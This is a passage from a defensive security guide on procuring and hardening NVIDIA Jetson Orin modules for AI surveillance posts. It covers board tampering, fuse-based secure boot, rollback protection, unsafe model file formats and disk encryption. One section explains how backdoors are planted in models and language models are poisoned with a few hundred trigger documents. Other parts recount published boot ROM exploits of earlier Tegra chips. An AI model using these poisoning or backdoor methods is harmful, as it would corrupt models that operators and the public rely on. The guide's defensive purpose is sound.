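So they have only a 38% chance of finding even one, assuming they recognise an altered board when they see it. They would have to inspect 99 boards to raise this to 95%. If the adversary altered only one board, inspecting 20 would find it 9% of the time. Sampling is a reasonable way to detect careless manufacturing, but to detect deliberate tampering the buyer should inspect every board, or at least those going to the most sensitive posts.

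In practice, a buyer cannot check Orin's silicon for tampering and has to trust it. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues showed in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013) that an attacker could sabotage a circuit by changing only the chemical treatment of its transistors, which leaves the visible wiring unchanged. Changes to the layout are easier to detect. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues photographed four chips under an electron microscope and compared the images with design files in which they had made 40 small changes. They found 37 of the changes, and the three they missed were all in the newest chip, which was made with a 28-nanometre process. Orin is made with a finer 8-nanometre process. The method also destroys the chip and requires the manufacturer's design files, which NVIDIA does not give to customers.

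After the hardware comparison, the buyer reads the fuses, which should be blank or hold exactly the key that the buyer generated. Any other result is a reason to reject the module. NVIDIA documents a way to read fuses through the Linux kernel, but a kernel that came with the device could report false values. A safer method is to start the module in recovery mode with the buyer's own software, loaded from a clean computer, and read the fuses from there. If the fuses hold the buyer's key, this shows that the module will accept that key, but not that the private key is unknown to anyone else.

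Erasing all storage and reinstalling the software removes more risk for the effort than any other acceptance step. The buyer installs an image built from NVIDIA's published package, using a computer that has never been connected to the delivered devices. This has to include the boot flash and its settings as well as the main storage, because an ordinary reinstallation of Linux can leave the start-up software unchanged. An external drive has a processor with its own software, which survives erasure, so a cautious buyer replaces the drive with one from another source. Reflashing also doesn't remove hardware implants or replace the software inside cameras, network chips and USB hubs.

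Finally, the buyer reads the storage back and compares its hashes with those of the reference image, then checks the signatures on each stage of the start-up software. Some areas differ on every device, so the comparison has to go partition by partition. On a few units, a technician should read the flash chip with an external programmer rather than through the device. A match proves only that the device holds the same software as the reference. If an attacker altered the integrator's software before the reference image was built, every device will be compromised and still match.

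### Accepting the model file

Many operators load models from unknown websites, even though some model files can run code. Python's "pickle" format, which developers have long used to save models, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call almost any function on the computer. The code runs when someone loads the file, before the model processes any input.

PyTorch, the most widely used library for training neural networks, has loaded only weights and simple data by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025. In earlier versions, a flaw (CVE-2025-32434) let a malicious file run code even if the user had chosen this restricted mode. Devices on an old JetPack may well have one of these earlier versions.

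The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only the names, dimensions and values of the weights. ONNX, a common format for moving models between programs, describes a network as a series of standard operations. It is mostly safe, but a model may need a non-standard operation from a separate compiled library. The buyer should examine that library like any other software.

A TensorRT engine file is a poor format for accepting a model from a supplier. Some engines contain code for the main processor as well as the GPU, and TensorRT won't load these unless the program explicitly allows it. The buyer should ask for the weights as safetensors or ONNX and compile the engine in its own laboratory. TensorRT chooses its algorithms by timing them, so two engines built from the same weights may differ, and the laboratory can't confirm a supplier's engine by building its own and comparing hashes.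 It should build one engine for each type of device, test it, and send that exact file to every device of that type.

Model signing protects model files between the laboratory and the device. The signer computes a hash of each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the public key can then detect a changed, missing or added file. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025. Two signatures are useful. The laboratory checks the developer's signature on receipt, and the device checks the operator's own signature before loading the engine. TensorRT does not make the second check, so the operator's program has to.

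A signature shows who released a model and that nobody has changed it since. It does not protect against a dishonest developer or training data that someone tampered with.

### Backdoors planted in training

A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes an early example, a road-sign classifier that mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign had a particular sticker on it. The backdoor persisted after the classifier was retrained for a different task, and the sticker reduced the retrained model's accuracy by 25% on average. This is worrying for anyone whose supplier adapts a downloaded model, as most suppliers do.

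For the surveillance posts, the worst backdoor would stop the model from reporting vehicles with a certain painted mark. The posts would pass every ordinary test, because none of the test pictures would contain the mark.

An attacker can do something like this without controlling the whole training process. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much training data an attacker has to corrupt. The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each poisoned document began as ordinary text, continued with a short trigger phrase and ended in random words, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever it read the trigger. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two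 smaller sizes and trained every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

Training on 100 poisoned documents did not reliably create the backdoor, but training on 250 did at every model size, even though the largest model had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents were about 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. This experiment suggests that an attacker needs a roughly fixed number of documents, and almost anyone can put 250 on the web. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison.

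The experiment taught models to produce gibberish, which is easy to teach and does little damage. It did not test image models, so it does not show that 250 pictures would corrupt a vehicle detector. But a supplier's claim that 99.99% of its training data is clean is not reassuring, because the remaining 0.01% of a million training pictures would be 100 pictures.

Some backdoors can be detected after they are planted. For image classifiers, *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a search for the smallest patch that makes the model assign any picture to a given class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, that patch is probably a trigger. The method is weaker against large or diffuse triggers, and it was not designed for backdoors that make a model miss objects. For language models, *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at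 Microsoft, 2026) described a scanner that exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner can reconstruct a trigger without advance information about the backdoor, but it needs the model's weights and works best if the trigger always produces the same output.

A clean scan rules out the simpler backdoors, but there is also a theoretical reason not to expect much more from it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that, if standard digital signatures are secure, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor that nobody can find by querying the model in any feasible amount of time. For certain simple kinds of network, even someone who examines the weights cannot find it. The construction is mathematical, and no one is known to have used it in a weapon, but defenders should assume that an OC4 adversary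 that controls the training can beat a public scanner.

The operator gets more protection from controlling where the model comes from. It can train the final model itself on pictures from its own cameras, starting from a base model whose origin it knows. If it has to buy a finished model, it can run a second model from an unrelated supplier on the same recorded footage and have people review the cases where the outputs differ. Two unrelated suppliers are unlikely to have planted the same trigger. The comparison catches a backdoor only if the trigger appears in the footage, so the operator should repeat it with recordings from the field.

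### When the buyer distrusts the vendor's country

This section has so far assumed that the vendor is trustworthy and that the adversary is somewhere between vendor and buyer. Many governments cannot assume that an American vendor is trustworthy. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, publicly summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a data-centre chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' demands for location tracking in exported chips, and unnamed American experts who had supposedly said that tracking and remote shutdown were already mature technologies. It published no technical evidence.

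NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, denied the allegation on 5 August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a hidden control in a chip would help hackers, and that NVIDIA's chips neither have nor should have one. This is a sound engineering argument against building such a control, but it doesn't prove that the chips lack one. China's accusation is also weak evidence, because China had a commercial motive to discourage purchases of American chips. Outsiders cannot determine whether the chips contain a hidden control without NVIDIA's chip designs.

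Since then the United States has moved closer to requiring the kind of tracking China complained about. The Chip Security Act would make exporters of advanced chips include a way to check whether the chips have been diverted. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, statements by the companies holding the chips, or signals from the chips. The semiconductor industry's association called such mandates "potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that they could do it. NVIDIA did not respond when asked to confirm this.

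*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the Act that a House committee passed in March 2026, which gives the government up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the defence bill's negotiated text on 8 December, but the bill had not yet become law.

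NVIDIA already requires newer cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tracking software for data centres. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates location partly from communication delays. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server receives a chip's reply within two milliseconds of sending a request, the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate that the accuracy is about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. That would help to show which country a chip is in but is too coarse to locate a surveillance post.

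US export controls on advanced chips probably don't cover the AGX Orin. The rules rate a chip by multiplying its trillions of operations per second, counted without the speedup for sparse networks, by the number of bits in each operand. The AGX Orin scores 137.5 × 8, or 1,100, which is below the lowest threshold for an advanced chip, 1,600. The newer Thor T5000 scores about 4,100, so its status depends on other criteria. A government planning to move to Thor should check that status before it signs a contract.

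A buyer who distrusts the United States can't rule out a hidden control by inspecting the chip, but can make one harder to use. A remote shutdown command has to reach the device, and if the posts connect only to headquarters, over the operator's own encrypted radio link, NVIDIA has no obvious way to send one. Before deployment, the operator can run several devices on a monitored network for a few weeks and look for unexpected traffic. This test would miss a control that stays inactive until a certain date.

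### What procurement law requires

American law now requires checks like those described above, but contractors cannot yet follow the requirement. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, directs the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) reproduces the text. The framework must cover counterfeit parts, poisoned data, tampering and theft, and it applies to a model's weights, its training data and the software used to test it. The Pentagon must then write the framework into its contract rules.

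The law sets no deadline for any of this. It required only a progress report to Congress, due on 16 June 2026 according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). Elevate's *AI Framework for CMMC*, a consultancy's guide written after that date, says the framework is still not final, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published one since. The guide nevertheless lists the framework's "core requirements", including an inventory of AI systems and the logging of every output. The statute doesn't contain these requirements, so they are the consultancy's expectations, and a buyer has reason to be wary of any supplier who already claims to comply.

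Even a finished framework may do little to protect a Jetson in the field. The law requires the Pentagon to put the most capable AI systems first and to match security to the harm that theft or tampering would cause, so a vehicle detector will be a low priority.

The Pentagon is also supposed to build the framework on its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a scheme for checking contractors' information security that is itself in doubt. Alspach (2026), in *CMMC*, reports that in July the Pentagon suspended a requirement for outside assessments, which was due to apply to many contractors from 10 November 2026. Contractors must still meet an existing federal standard, NIST SP 800-171, but they mostly assess themselves, and the government carries out selected checks. The law firm McGuireWoods (2026) notes that they must also still report cyber incidents, and that the government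 can use the False Claims Act against those who fail to comply.

A carrier-board maker could pass a CMMC assessment with full marks and still ship boards that someone had tampered with on the factory floor, because CMMC was not designed to detect altered circuit boards. In *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, Harper (2026) quotes the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, complaining that the scheme is all about data and does not mention the resilience of a manufacturing line.

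Two other provisions of the same act may eventually help more with accepting models. Section 1512 requires a security policy for all AI used within the Pentagon. The policy must address counterfeit parts and data poisoning, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Section 1533 requires a framework for assessing models, including testing procedures and security requirements. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) gives its deadline as June 2027. A Senate bill would also make AI contractors report stolen weights within 72 hours, but it would apply only to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more (Vincent, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, 2026), and few suppliers of Jetson software have one.

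The firmest American rules concern a product's country of origin:

- Section 889 of the fiscal 2019 act bars federal agencies from buying certain telecommunications and video equipment from five Chinese companies, including Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision. Cameras sold under other brands can contain Huawei-designed chips, so the name on the case is not enough.
- Section 848 of the fiscal 2020 act stops the Pentagon from buying drones with Chinese flight controllers, radios, cameras or gimbals. It does not name the carrier board of an onboard AI computer.
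- Section 5949 of the fiscal 2023 act will restrict federal purchases of electronics containing chips from three Chinese makers from December 2027. One of them, YMTC, makes flash memory of the kind found in external drives. Crowell & Moring noted a proposed rule to implement it in February 2026.
- Section 1532 of the fiscal 2026 act orders the Pentagon to keep AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek out of its systems.

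These bans are easier to enforce than a duty to inspect, and they remove some suppliers whom a hostile government could coerce. But someone could still tamper with an American-made carrier board in a customs warehouse. The ban on DeepSeek is also hard to apply because anyone can download the company's models and build on them. A laboratory can look for lightly retrained copies by comparing a supplier's weights with the published ones, since light retraining changes the weights only slightly. It will have more trouble recognising a model trained from scratch on DeepSeek's outputs.

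Until the Pentagon finishes its framework, the buyer has to put the missing requirements into the contract. For the surveillance posts, the contract could require unfused modules, serial numbers sent separately, developer-signed weights in a data-only format, and a record of where the training data came from. It should also let the buyer X-ray any board and reject the whole shipment if one has been altered. The supplier will charge for this, and a small one may refuse, so the buyer should find out before deploying the boards.

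## Fusing keys and checking each boot stage

After a module has passed its acceptance tests, the owner can make it reject start-up software from anyone else. This requires a key in the chip's fuses and a chain of signature checks that starts from that key and continues until Linux has loaded. If either is missing, someone with a cable can install software within a few minutes that requests the disk keys from the device.

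### From the fused key to the kernel

The owner first generates a key pair. The private key signs the start-up software and stays in the owner's laboratory, ideally inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs files without releasing the key. The public key checks signatures and doesn't need to be secret. NVIDIA's guide for Jetson owners, *Secure Boot*, explains that the fuses hold only a hash of the public key. The hash takes up 64 bytes, compared with 384 for a 3,072-bit RSA key.

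On a fused Orin, start-up then works like this:

1. The boot ROM reads the owner's public key from flash, hashes it and compares the result with the fuses. An attacker can put a different key in flash, but its hash won't match.
2. The boot ROM uses the public key to check the signatures on the configuration table and on MB1, the first replaceable stage.
3. MB1 checks MB2, and MB2 checks UEFI.
4. UEFI checks the Linux loader, the kernel and the files that the kernel needs to start.
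5. The kernel checks its modules, which are drivers and other pieces of code that it loads as needed.

The fused key verifies boot stages only up to and including UEFI. UEFI then checks the kernel with its own set of keys, which the owner must also generate. A platform key signs the key-exchange keys, and these sign a database of keys that UEFI accepts for Linux files. A second database lists keys and files that UEFI must reject. An owner can turn on these checks without burning any fuses, but an attacker with a cable could then replace UEFI itself, so NVIDIA strongly recommends doing both.

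An assessor should also ask how the owner turned on the UEFI checks. If the owner enabled them while installing the software, nobody can turn them off without reinstalling it. If a technician enabled them later from the Linux prompt, someone with access to the UEFI menu can reset the keys. NVIDIA recommends the Linux method only for development.

Orin keeps spare copies of the kernel in separate partitions, and UEFI tries them when the main copy fails to start. An owner who forgets to sign the spares may not notice until the main kernel is damaged and the device can't boot.

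NVIDIA's kernel build does not sign kernel modules by default. In permissive mode, the kernel still loads unsigned modules and only marks itself as "tainted". A fielded device should use restrictive mode, which blocks them.

The chain ends there and does not cover the engine file or ordinary programs, including the inference program. An adversary who can write to the disk can therefore replace the model on a device that passes every start-up check, unless the operator has encrypted the disk or checks the model's signature separately.

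### What each fuse does

| Fuse | What it holds | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| PublicKeyHash | Hash of the owner's public key | Decides whose start-up software the module accepts |
| PkcPubkeyHash1 and 2 | Hashes of two spare public keys | Let the owner retire a stolen signing key |
| SecureBootKey | A 32-byte secret key | Decrypts the bootloader, if the owner has encrypted it |
| OemK1 and OemK2 | Two 32-byte secret keys | Protect other keys, including those in the encrypted key blob (EKB) |
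| PscOdmStatic | Settings for OemK1 and OemK2 | Limits each key to one purpose, such as encryption |
| BootSecurityInfo | A row of switches | Selects the signature type and turns on bootloader encryption and the OEM keys |
| OptInEnable | One bit | Turns on rollback protection |
| ArmJtagDisable | One bit | Closes a hardware debugging port |
| SecurityMode | One bit | Blocks nearly all later changes to the fuses |

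PublicKeyHash protects against altered software, while SecureBootKey only hides the bootloader's contents. OemK1 protects the EKB, the store in flash from which the trusted execution environment takes the owner's keys, so it is usually the most valuable secret in the chip. An adversary who learns it can work towards the disk key without having to defeat the signature checks.

A fuse bit can change only from 0 to 1, so a fuse value of 1 can become 3 or 5 but not 4, which would need the lowest bit to return to 0. The owner therefore can't undo a bit set by mistake, though they can still set one they missed until they burn SecurityMode.

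The fuse-burning tool burns fuses in the order its configuration file lists them and does not check whether one depends on another. SecurityMode has to come last because most other fuses can't be burned after it. NVIDIA recommends burning all the fuses in one operation, after a dry run that performs the checks without burning anything. A government with 220 modules should also practice on two or three that it is willing to lose.

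Orin has room for three public keys, and it accepts software signed with any of them until the owner revokes that key. The owner can revoke only the first two. All three must be in the fuses from the start, so an owner who burns only one cannot retire it if its private key is stolen. But each extra key adds another private key that a thief could steal. The spare private keys should be kept in separate safes, and the third should leave its safe only in an emergency. Thor has room for 16 keys, 15 of them revocable.

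Revocation only works on devices that receive the update. An adversary who has captured a post can keep it off the network, and the post will continue to accept the stolen key.

If the integrator insists on keeping the fused key, it can build the operator's public key into MB2, which then accepts only UEFI software signed by the operator. The operator can then update UEFI without asking the integrator. This is only a partial remedy because the integrator still signs MB2 and could replace it with a version containing another key.

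### Keeping the keys from the production line

If a factory burns the fuses from an unencrypted file, anyone who can copy it gets the secret keys. NVIDIA's *Factory Secure Key and Expansion Key Provisioning* describes how to avoid this. The owner generates a one-time RSA key pair and sends NVIDIA the public half. NVIDIA returns two secret keys, encrypted so that only the owner can decrypt them. It derives these keys from root keys stored in Orin's internal ROM and from text strings unique to each customer.

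At a secure site, the owner uses the two keys to encrypt and sign the fuse values. The factory receives only the encrypted package. Its staff put the module into recovery mode and send it the package with a small program. The chip decrypts the values internally, and the program then burns them.

NVIDIA counts a fuse burn as successful only if one message appears on the factory's computer and another on the module's serial output. The contract should therefore require the factory to save both logs for every serial number.

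The tool can also make an unencrypted package, for development or for owners who trust their factory. Both kinds work equally well on the production line, so a factory working quickly won't notice which one it has. The owner should check the package type before sending it.

Every Orin has the same root keys, so anyone who extracted them from one chip could probably decrypt every package they had saved, including packages from years earlier. For Thor, NVIDIA moved the root keys from ROM into the chip's logic circuits, which may make them harder to extract. NVIDIA could presumably decrypt the packages too, since it derives the customers' keys.

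NVIDIA's tool for burning many modules at once creates another risk because it gives all of them the same fuse configuration. Sharing a public key hash is harmless, but sharing OemK1 would violate the requirement in the example threat model for the 200 surveillance posts that no captured post may hold a key that unlocks another. The factory would therefore need a separate package for each post. At that scale, it is probably easier for the government to burn the fuses in its own laboratory.

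### Mistakes, and how to notice them

NVIDIA's guide prints sample values for every key. If a technician copies the sample public key hash, the module rejects all the owner's software, because the owner doesn't have the matching private key. The module is then scrap, but the mistake is obvious. Copying a sample SecureBootKey or OemK1 is harder to notice, because the module still works normally even though anyone who has read the guide knows the key.

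In the forum thread *Secure Boot Fusing Issue on Jetson Orin Nano*, the poster built a secret boot key from the same digit patterns as NVIDIA's samples and then published it in the question. The configuration also appears to mismatch signature types, since the signing key's file name suggests RSA but the BootSecurityInfo value, 0x20B, selects ECDSA P-521. A module fused that way would presumably reject anything the poster signed with that key. A script run before fusing would catch both the sample-like key and the mismatch by comparing the fuse file with NVIDIA's published samples and the configured signature type with the actual key.

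BootSecurityInfo causes another problem on newer modules. In *Jetson Orin flashing with UEFI and disk encrytion*, a reply apparently from NVIDIA's staff explains that the factory now sets this fuse to 0x1E0 before sale. The owner must combine that value with their own using a bitwise OR, which sets a bit if either value has it. Suppose the owner wants RSA signatures (bit 0), bootloader encryption (bit 3) and the OEM keys (bit 9), which together make 0x209:

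| | Hexadecimal | Binary |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's value | 0x209 | 0010 0000 1001 |
| Set at the factory | 0x1E0 | 0001 1110 0000 |
| Value to burn | 0x3E9 | 0011 1110 1001 |

An owner who requests plain 0x209 is asking the tool to leave four bits at 0 when they are already 1. An inspector may also mistake 0x1E0 on a new module for a sign of tampering. The inspector should have NVIDIA's bulletin about this fuse to hand, which covers all Orin modules according to a reply in the thread *Where I can get doc to explain Fuse Configuration File*.

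The other common omission is SecurityMode. A device without it starts normally, so the only sign is the fuse itself, which reads 0. The owner's public key hash is still fairly safe. To turn it into the hash of another key, an attacker could only add 1s, so the new hash would need a 1 wherever the old one has a 1. For random hashes, each of the 512 bits satisfies this with a probability of 3/4, and all of them do with a probability of

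(3/4)^512 ≈ 10^-64.

But an attacker who can run privileged code may be able to corrupt the hash by burning one extra bit, which would permanently disable the device. If the spare key slots are empty, the attacker may also be able to burn their own hash into one of them.

A mistake can also appear years later, during an update. Once the owner has burned OemK1, the device won't start unless the EKB contains a key that UEFI uses to authenticate its settings. OE4T, a community project that builds Linux for Jetson, warns that secured devices moving to release 35.5.0 from an earlier version in that series need this key added. If the government sent such an update to all 200 posts by radio without the key, every device could fail to start.

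Reading back the fuses is not enough to show that secure boot works. The laboratory should also try to start a fused module with unsigned software, with software signed by the wrong key, and with correctly signed software that has had one byte changed after signing. It should repeat these tests for the bootloader, UEFI, the kernel and a kernel module, both from flash and in recovery mode. If any of this software runs, the boot chain has a gap at that stage.

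### UEFI's settings in flash

In *Protecting UEFI secure boot configuration from physical attack*, a forum user pointed out that an attacker could rewrite UEFI's stored keys. The user planned to avoid this by building the critical settings into the UEFI program itself, which the fused key already protects. This works, but changing a key then means releasing a new version of UEFI.

NVIDIA's guide now documents a defence that keeps the settings changeable. The owner puts a secret 128-bit key in the EKB. At start-up, UEFI has a program in the trusted execution environment compute a check value from the settings and this key, and UEFI stops the boot if the value is wrong. An attacker who edits the flash can't produce the right value without the key.

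NVIDIA says this makes any tampering detectable, but an assessor should test whether that includes restoring old flash contents. An attacker could copy the whole flash chip, wait until the owner revokes a stolen signing key, and then write the old contents back. Their check value may still be valid because the contents were genuine when copied. The laboratory can repeat these steps with a flash programmer and see whether the module starts.

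### Patched flaws and old signatures

Orin's own start-up software has had serious flaws. In February 2025, NVIDIA disclosed that someone with physical access could load untrusted code through UEFI in recovery mode. heise online's *AI platforms* calls the flaw CVE-2025-0148, but NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) and GCVE's *CVE-2024-0148* (2025) both correspond to CVE-2024-0148, which is the number to use when searching a fleet's patch records. The flaw was in UEFI itself, the last boot stage that the fused key protects, so correct fuses would probably not have prevented the attack.

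The public databases are unreliable about the remedy too. OpenCVE's *CVE 2024 0148* (2025) scores the flaw at 7.6 (high) and says that the vendor has provided no fix, but NVIDIA fixed it in Jetson Linux 35.6.1 and 36.4.3, according to a staff reply in *Impact of cve-2024-0148 on NVidia Orin NX and Orin Nano*. The official record names only the AGX Orin and NVIDIA's industrial IGX Orin, but in *Vulnerability(CVE‑2024‑0148) On Jetson Orin NX*, someone replying for NVIDIA guessed that the whole Orin family was affected because it shares the same firmware. Operators with Orin NX or Nano modules should assume that those modules are affected.

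A second flaw, CVE-2025-33182, followed in October 2025. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* describes it as improper authentication in UEFI and lists Jetson Linux 35.6.2 and earlier as affected, with a fix in 35.6.3. These releases belong to the old JetPack 5 line, which an operator may still use because a camera driver was never updated.

Limeng asked which code change had fixed another flaw, CVE-2025-23270, and was told that NVIDIA has no separate patch for it and that customers must move to the newer version. After upgrading a fielded device, operators have to test the whole system again, including the camera drivers and the model, which is one reason they put off upgrading.

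A patched post will still boot the old version, because the owner signed both versions and signatures in this scheme don't expire. Suppose an adversary captured one of the 200 posts in 2024 and copied its vulnerable UEFI. In 2026, the adversary gets an hour alone with a patched post and writes the old UEFI to its flash. The signature is valid, so the post boots the old UEFI and the old attack works again.

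Rollback protection prevents this. NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection through Ratcheting* explains that each piece of start-up software has a version number, and the device rejects any software whose number is below a minimum stored in hardware, typically in fuses. Because fuse bits only go from 0 to 1, the minimum can rise but never fall. On Orin, the owner must burn the OptInEnable fuse to turn on rollback protection, and key revocation also requires this fuse.

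Orin does not have enough fuses to store a minimum version for every component. NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection* says that MB1's configuration table, which is in flash, holds the minimum versions for MB2 and everything after it, including UEFI. The owner's signature stops an attacker from editing that table, but an attacker who could restore an older signed table along with the older software would also restore the older minimum versions. A laboratory should therefore test rolling back every component and the table to the same old release, as well as rolling back UEFI alone.

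Raising the minimum version burns a fuse, so it can't be undone. If the new release turns out to crash in cold weather, the operator can't go back to the old one. Running a release on part of the fleet for a few weeks before raising the minimum is sensible, although attackers can still use the old version during that time.

### How earlier Tegra chips fell

NVIDIA could replace the software that contained the flaws above, but nobody can replace the boot ROM. Researchers have broken the boot ROMs of two earlier generations of the Tegra chips that Orin descends from.

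The Tegra X1 came out in 2015 and became a target because Nintendo used it in the Switch games console. Researchers could not read the boot ROM at first, because the chip locks it before starting other software. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) describes how several groups briefly disturbed the supply voltage to make the chip skip the instruction that sets the lock. They could then read the code and look for ordinary programming errors.

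In 2018, Katherine Temkin and the group ReSwitched published one such error, which they named Fusée Gelée. In recovery mode, the boot ROM did not check the length given in a USB request and copied too much data into memory, which let the sender overwrite the instructions that would run next. Attackers needed only a cable and a way to force recovery mode. NVIDIA could correct chips it had not yet shipped, but the millions already in consoles and Jetson modules stayed vulnerable.

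Bittner and colleagues tested whether the next chip, the Tegra X2 of 2016, had the same weakness to voltage faults, using a Jetson TX2 and cheap, widely available equipment. In the readable part of the boot ROM, they found a hidden loader that NVIDIA uses to examine faulty chips. The loader runs any code sent to it without checking a signature, and is protected only by a check of whether certain fuses are set. The researchers disturbed the voltage during that check so that the chip took the wrong branch.

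Their automated search first succeeded after about eight hours. Once they knew the right timing, the attack usually took less than two seconds. They extracted the complete boot ROM and the keys that decrypt MB1. The ROM probably also contained the X2's version of the factory provisioning keys. The researchers point out that someone could hide a small implant in a device to repeat the attack at every start. This would be a serious problem for a surveillance post that an adversary can open and put back.

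NVIDIA repeated the experiment, confirmed the result and told the researchers that all its newer Tegra chips contain countermeasures. It also suggested covering the board with tough epoxy or fixed metal shielding. This helps against a hurried attacker, but someone with a laboratory can move the chip to a custom board.

Katze presented the third break in *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain* at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Germany, in December 2025. The work began in 2024 with a headset whose maker had shut down the servers needed to activate it. Katze found two flaws in bootloader software, used fault injection to read the boot ROM of an X2 development kit, and then discovered an error in its USB recovery mode. That error affects every X2 and cannot be patched. The attack also worked on the computer in some Tesla cars.

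On both chips, a difficult physical attack exposed the code, and studying the code revealed a flaw that others could exploit over USB. The physical attack has to succeed only once, on one chip in a laboratory. In RAND's terms, an adversary with OC3 or OC4 resources can carry out the physical attack, and an OC1 thief may then be able to exploit the flaw.

### What a clean record would prove

Bittner and colleagues tested the X2, and Katze's flaw affects only the X2, so neither result shows that Orin is vulnerable. Orin may be stronger, since NVIDIA says it has added countermeasures. Bittner and colleagues saw evidence of this in leaked source code for a later version of the X1, which repeated important checks and used other methods to resist faults. Oddly, they did not find those protections in the X2.

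The countermeasures may not stop every method of fault injection. NVIDIA has applied for a patent on a circuit that lets one part of a chip monitor another part's voltage, but this does not prove that Orin contains the circuit. Bittner and colleagues warn that a detector may miss voltage disturbances of some shapes, and that attackers can also inject faults with electromagnetic pulses. Keeping the boot ROM secret is not a dependable defence either, since the leaked X1 code helped Bittner and colleagues understand the X2.

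Even if nobody had published a break of Orin's boot ROM, that would be weak evidence that none exists. The X1's recovery-mode flaw became public about three years after the chip appeared. The X2's voltage attack became public after five years, and its recovery-mode flaw after almost ten. The Jetson AGX Orin went on sale in 2022, so on the X2's schedule a voltage attack would appear in about 2027 and a recovery-mode flaw in about 2032. A standard module that enters service now would still be in use in 2027, and an Industrial module would still be in use in 2032. Two older chips are too few for a forecast, but they show that four years without a published break is not unusual.

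Whether an attack is published also depends on who is looking for one. People attacked the X1 to run their own software on a games console, and Katze wanted to rescue a headset. Hobbyists have less reason to attack Orin, because it is mostly in machines they don't own and NVIDIA sells development kits that run any software without an attack. A state laboratory that broke Orin would have strong reason to keep the attack secret.

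Some owners will want to remove the risk by disabling recovery mode. An older edition of NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* lists a fuse bit that does this on Xavier, the generation between the X2 and Orin. The current guide lists no such bit for Orin, so the owner would need to ask NVIDIA whether one exists. Leaving the recovery signal unconnected on the carrier board stops a passer-by with a cable, but an adversary who seizes the device can move the module to a different board.

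The operator of the 200 posts should therefore plan for someone to break the boot ROM while the posts are in service. If each post has its own OemK1, an adversary who breaks one post still has to capture another to read that one's keys. But a single capture would expose the shared weights in hours instead of the six months that the threat model assumes. The operator needs to decide in advance how it would respond right after such a talk, for instance whether it could withdraw the most exposed posts or switch them to a less valuable model.

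## Encrypting storage and releasing its key at boot

Secure boot does not keep the data on the disk secret, so the owner also has to encrypt the storage. But a device that restarts unattended after a power cut, such as one at a surveillance post, carries everything needed to decrypt its own storage, and anyone who captures the device gets that too.

Encryption can still help, because an adversary may hold the chip containing the secret without being able to read it. On Jetson, a program in the trusted execution environment (TEE) releases a passphrase early in each boot and then rejects further requests until the next restart. An adversary who can run their own code before that cutoff gets the passphrase without breaking any encryption, so the protection is only as strong as the code that runs in those first few seconds.

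### From the fuse to the passphrase

Jetson uses LUKS, the standard Linux format for disk encryption, and NVIDIA's *Disk Encryption* describes the same scheme for the AGX Orin, Orin NX and Orin Nano. LUKS encrypts the data with a random master key and stores that key in a header at the start of the partition, encrypted under a passphrase. Anyone with both the passphrase and the header can recover the master key.

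NVIDIA's *Disk Encryption Concepts* explains where the passphrase comes from. At start-up:

1. The TEE decrypts the encrypted key blob (EKB) with a key derived from the OemK1 fuse. The EKB contains a disk key that the owner chose.
2. The TEE combines the disk key with the chip's unique identifier, the ECID, to make a key for this device.
3. It combines the device key with the disk's identifier, the UUID, to make the passphrase.
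4. A small program in the normal world collects the passphrase and passes it to the Linux tool that opens the disk.
5. The same program tells the TEE to stop answering passphrase requests until the next restart.

Steps 2 and 3 use the same key derivation function, KDF, from the US standard NIST SP 800-108:

device key = KDF(disk key, "luks-srv-ecid", ECID)

passphrase = KDF(device key, "luks-srv-passphrase-unique", disk UUID)

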